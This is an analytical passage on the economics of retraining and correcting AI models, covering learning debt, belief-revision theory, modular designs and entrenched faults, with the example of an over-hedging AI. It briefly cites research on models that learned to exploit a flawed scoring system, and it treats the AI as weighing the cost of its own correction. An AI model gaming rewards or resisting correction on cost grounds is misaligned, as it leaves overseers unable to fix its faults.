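Companies face a similar choice with models that detect fraud or forecast demand, which become less accurate as the world changes. In *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Katz (2026) calls the gap between a frozen model and one that had kept learning "learning debt", and recommends retraining when the expected cost of a stale model exceeds the cost of replacing it. *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026) estimates the debt by comparing the model in use with a "shadow" version. It lists validation, governance and disruption to users, as well as computing, among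 the costs of retraining too early.

Other systems retrain whenever they detect a change in the data. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) reports that such systems tend to retrain far too often when retraining is expensive. *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2026) notes that a detected change does not necessarily make retraining worthwhile, and that relatively few studies have directly examined when to retrain models. Similarly, an AI that notices it hedges too much still has to work out whether a correction is worth the cost.

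Retraining also takes time. *When to Retrain* (2026) points out that the old model keeps making predictions until its replacement is ready, so some harm continues after the decision to retrain. Besides keeping or retraining the model, *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) considers alerting someone or restoring an earlier version, each with its own cost. The developer of the hedging AI could warn readers about the hedges now and correct the hedging in the next round of training.

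If each round of retraining costs more than the last because the data keep accumulating, it can make sense to space the rounds further and further apart. *The Challenger* (2025) compares such a schedule with an even one. Suppose a round costs 1 unit for every month of data. Retraining every month for 32 months would cost 1 + 2 + … + 32 = 528 units. Retraining only in months 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 would cost 63, but a fault that appeared in month 17 would remain until month 32.

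### Conservatism as a preference

Doyle (1991), in *Rational Belief Revision*, weighs beliefs much as the decision model weighs dispositions. He argues that the reasons for conserving beliefs are economic rather than logical, because beliefs are useful for acting and take resources to acquire. In his theory, a reasoner revises by choosing the set of beliefs it most prefers overall. Its preferences can reflect anything from the computation required to moral principles.

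Conservatism then follows from always preferring to believe more rather than less. Doyle proves that reasoners with this preference will obey the standard rules of belief revision, including the rule that giving up a claim one never believed should change nothing. Reasoners with different preferences may break that rule. When asked to give up a claim they never believed, they may drop another belief they would rather not hold.

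Making the smallest possible change is a poor policy when most of the cost of retraining doesn't depend on the size of the change. Suppose a serious fault has already justified a training round. Correcting the hedging in the same round would add only 2 to the cost and bring a benefit of 10. Following Harman's rule of minimal change would mean correcting only the serious fault, which would forgo a net gain of 8 if the corrections don't interfere with each other.

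Doyle also warns against always protecting the most valued belief. If someone has 1,001 beliefs of almost equal value and must give up either the most valuable one or the other thousand, a rule that compares only the best belief on each side would give up the thousand. An AI would make the same mistake if it rejected every correction that slightly harmed its most valued ability.

Adding up gains and losses avoids this, but it requires a common scale, and users and developers may rank the outcomes differently. Doyle proves that no method of combining partial rankings can meet all the conditions one would want it to meet. The AI therefore cannot find the figure of 10 for the hedging by measurement alone.

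### One change for every copy

A developer who corrects a network can install the new weights on every machine that runs it, whereas a person who breaks a habit changes only themselves. If each copy gains 10, one correction applied to k copies gives a total of 10k − 102, so the correction is worth making once there are 11 copies.

Regol and colleagues include the amount of use in their measure of how expensive retraining is:

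α = c / (e × N)

If retraining costs c, each error costs e, and the model makes N predictions per period, retraining saves money when the reduction in error rate, added up over the remaining periods, is more than α = c/(eN). For example, if retraining costs $1,000, an error costs $0.10, and one copy gives 10,000 answers a month, then α is 1, and the error rate over ten months would have to be more than 10 percentage points lower. With 100 copies, α is 0.01, and a reduction of just over 0.1 points would be enough.

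They also prove a limit on how many retrainings can be worthwhile. If T is the number of periods and L is the most that one more period's data can change a model's error rate, the best schedule includes at most T − √(α/L) retrainings. When T is 10 and L is 0.01, the limit for one copy (α = 1) is 10 − √100 = 0, so the developer should never retrain. For 100 copies (α = 0.01), the limit is nine, although fewer may be best.

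More copies multiply the damage from corrections as well as the gains. With damage of 0.5 per pair of corrections, no number of corrections is worthwhile for one copy, but seven are worthwhile for two copies because the copies share the cost of training. However many copies there are, the twenty-second correction does more harm than good, because in each copy it gains 10 but pairs with the 21 earlier corrections to do 21 × 0.5 = 10.5 of damage.

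When a network has many copies, the expense of revision is therefore a weaker reason to keep a disposition. The risk of damage is no weaker a reason, and undetected damage is more serious because every copy will have it. Testing that would be excessive for one copy may be well worth doing for a thousand.

### Saved weights and trials

Because a developer can restore saved weights, a correction can be worth trying even if it would otherwise lose on average. Suppose a correction has a 70% chance of gaining 10 and a 30% chance of causing damage that loses 30. It loses 2 on average, before counting the 2 it costs to make. If the developer tests the network and restores the old weights whenever the tests find damage, the correction loses 30 only when the tests miss the damage. With tests that catch 90% of failures, the average result before the cost is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 30 = 6.1. Tests that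 catch 45% would be enough to cover the cost of 2.

This works less well for large batches. If each of thirteen corrections has a 5% chance of doing hidden damage, there is a 49% chance that at least one does. Restoring the old weights would also undo the good corrections. The developer could store each correction as a separate low-rank update and find the bad one by switching off half the suspects at a time, which takes about four tests. But separately trained updates may not work well together. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), performance generally fell when more than one such update was active.

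Written instructions are even easier to reverse. *Training-Free Continual Learning for Multimodal Forecasting via Prompt Evolution* (2026) describes a forecasting system that improves by rewriting its own prompt. Each accepted update costs about $2, and anyone can read or undo it. But the model must process about 1,000 extra prompt tokens for every answer, which would cost about 0.02 cents on the example network at the earlier prices. After about 31,000 answers, this would exceed the $6 cost of fine-tuning on 10 million tokens.

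Developers can also test corrections on a copy of the AI before any user encounters them. Wybitul and colleagues tried three removal methods on the same six models, with four to six settings per method and five runs per setting, for a total of 360 to 540 attempts to remove biology. No one could run such an experiment on a person, because the first attempt would affect all the later ones.

Picking the best of many trials tends to exaggerate the gain, because the best result usually reflects luck as well as quality. In the forecasting system, gains on the data used to choose updates were two to three times as large as gains on held-out data. If the AI's estimate of 10 were exaggerated that much, the true gain would be between 3.3 and 5, and a round would need between 34 and 76 corrections to be worthwhile, instead of 13.

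### Designs that make change cheaper

A developer can reduce the cost of later changes by designing the network differently. One method is selective gradient masking, which Wybitul and colleagues used to separate biology from other subjects. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, describe how it works. In a model with 254 million weights, they reserved a small part of each layer for biology, then trained on three groups of text in different ways:

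- Text labeled as biology goes through the whole network, but the training step changes only the reserved weights.
- A tenth of the other text goes through with the reserved weights set to zero, so the network learns to manage without them.
- The remaining text trains all the weights in the usual way.

After training, the developer can remove the model's knowledge of biology by setting the reserved weights to zero. The model then needed 350 steps of further training to regain its former performance on biology, compared with only 50 for a model that had lost this knowledge through representation misdirection.

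The labels do not have to be complete. In a similar experiment with English and Spanish stories, 144 million tokens of Spanish had no label. After the researchers removed the reserved weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about a million tokens of it, because most of what it had learned from the unlabeled text was in the reserved weights.

With the separation, the biology model needed 5–6% more computing to do equally well on general subjects. If the much larger example network also needed 6% more, the extra computing would cost around $525,000. That would be worth paying if there were more than a 6% chance that the developer would otherwise have to retrain the whole network to remove the subject.

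Separation could also make later corrections less damaging. In Wybitul and colleagues' experiment, it made removing biology up to about four times less damaging. In the decision model, a fourfold reduction in the damage per pair, from 0.5 to 0.125, raises the best possible result from −32 to +160.

Roland and colleagues separated several subjects in a single training run. Their networks have a core that is always active and a small module for each chosen subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. Training on text about a subject always updates that subject's module but updates the core only some of the time. Switching a module off removes most of the network's ability in that subject, and switching it back on restores the ability without affecting the core.

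In a test with children's stories, a network with modules for four topics did as well on other topics as an ordinary network that had completed 94% of its training. In further tests with 4 to 20 modules, the figure was about 88%. The separation therefore had the same effect on the rest of the network as cutting its training by 6–12%. The largest models had 5 billion weights. Roland and colleagues caution that it may be impossible for any method to separate abilities that overlap heavily.

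The same approach can work for habits. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models so that the habit of exploiting a flawed scoring system formed in weights that could be removed. However, the resulting models often did worse on the intended task than models trained by other methods.

Facts can be kept outside the weights. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) trained models to look up facts such as Napoleon's birthplace in a database. Training did not reward the models for producing the answer from memory, so correcting a fact meant editing a database entry. On five tests of general language understanding, the models did about as well as ordinary models of the same size.

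*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a more flexible version with a database of up to 2.2 billion entries. A model with 360 million weights scored 36.9% on a set of trivia questions, compared with 18.6% for an ordinary model trained on the same text. But its score fell to 9.2% when the database was switched off. Each lookup also adds a step and lengthens the text the model has to process.

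These designs would not have helped much with a habit as widespread as the hedging. To isolate it, the developer would have had to recognize it as a possible problem and label examples of it before or during training.

Still, because such designs are possible, developers can excuse less by pointing to cost. An existing AI can't avoid the costs of its design and may reasonably take them into account. But if a developer builds the next network without separation to save 6% of the computing, later corrections will be expensive partly because of that choice.

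### Why deep faults are hard to remove

A policy based on cost takes some account of whether a disposition is good or bad, because correcting a worse disposition brings a larger gain. But the cost of a correction depends largely on how much else relies on the disposition, and as much can rely on a bad disposition as on a good one.

The philosopher William Wimsatt calls this kind of dependence generative entrenchment. In *Generative Entrenchment, Modularity and Evolvability*, Wimsatt and Schank (2004) explain it with a diagram in which arrows run from each part of an organism to the parts it affects. The more parts one can reach by following the arrows from a given part, the more entrenched that part is. If A affects B, and B affects C and D, then three parts depend on A, two on B, and none on C or D.

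In the simplest models, the chance that a change is an improvement falls exponentially with the number of dependent parts. If each part has a 95% chance of still working after a change, the chance that all of them still work is 60% for ten parts and 0.6% for a hundred.

Wimsatt (2006), in *Generative entrenchment and an evolutionary developmental biology for culture*, extends the idea to skills that people learn one after another, and *Engineering Design Principles in Natural and Artificial Systems* extends it to technology. A network may develop similar dependencies if its later abilities build on earlier ones. Training has an advantage over random mutation, though, because it can adjust the later abilities at the same time as the earlier ones.

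A policy based on cost tends to leave the deepest faults in place. Suppose a network has 100 bad dispositions, and correcting any of them gains 10 and costs 2. Correcting one of the 80 shallow ones also does 1 unit of damage, for a net gain of 7, while correcting one of the 20 deep ones does 15, for a net loss of 7. A round that corrects all the shallow ones gains 460 after a fixed cost of 100, and the deep ones remain. If the AI then treated a disposition's survival through many reviews as evidence that it was good, it would be trusting faults that had survived only because correcting them would do too much damage.

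Deep faults can also do more harm. Suppose an AI judges claims by how confident their source sounds, and its summaries, answers and advice all depend on this habit. Correcting the habit might damage all three, but keeping it continues to damage them too. Whether correction is worthwhile can therefore depend on the period over which the AI counts the harm. Suppose the fault does 1 unit of harm a month, and correcting it costs 2 units and does 15 units of damage, which later training repairs. Leaving aside the fixed cost, the correction is worthwhile if the network will be in use for more than 17 months.

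A defender of the policy can reply that deeply embedded features are often useful, and that this is why so much depends on them. Wimsatt and Schank's simulations give this some support. They built on Stuart Kauffman's simulations of populations of gene networks undergoing mutation and selection. In Kauffman's version, losing any good connection reduced fitness by the same amount, and about 45% of the good connections disappeared within 1,000 generations. Wimsatt and Schank made a loss more harmful when more genes depended on the connection. About half of the good connections still disappeared, but almost all the losses were among the less entrenched ones.

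In these simulations, however, a connection counted as good if it matched an ideal network chosen in advance. The simulations show that selection can preserve good connections when many others depend on them, but not that a connection that many others depend on is likely to be good.

A feature can also become useful because other things have adapted to it. A country whose roads and cars are designed for driving on the left has good reason to continue, even though driving on the right would work just as well. Similarly, an AI that hedges everything may have learned to express real doubt by hedging twice. If it stopped hedging settled facts, readers might misjudge how much doubt a single "probably" expresses until the AI adjusted its other hedges. This is a good reason to change the related habits together, but it doesn't show that hedging everything was a good habit.

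A fault can also become more entrenched while the AI waits to correct it. Suppose a network continues to train, and new abilities add 1 a month to the damage from correcting a fault. A correction that would gain 8 now would gain nothing in eight months. The schedule of one round every 20 months, which was best when the damage stayed constant, would come too late. The AI should correct faults that other abilities are likely to build on before they become entrenched, even if it has few other corrections to make in that round.

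When faults are already deep, the developer can train a new network, which need not have the same dependencies. Suppose that training it costs 5,000 and that it runs in 100 copies. Suppose also that removing each fault gains 10 in every copy and requires new training examples that cost 2 in total. Avoiding six deep faults would then justify the expense, provided that the developer knows how to change the training so that they don't come back.
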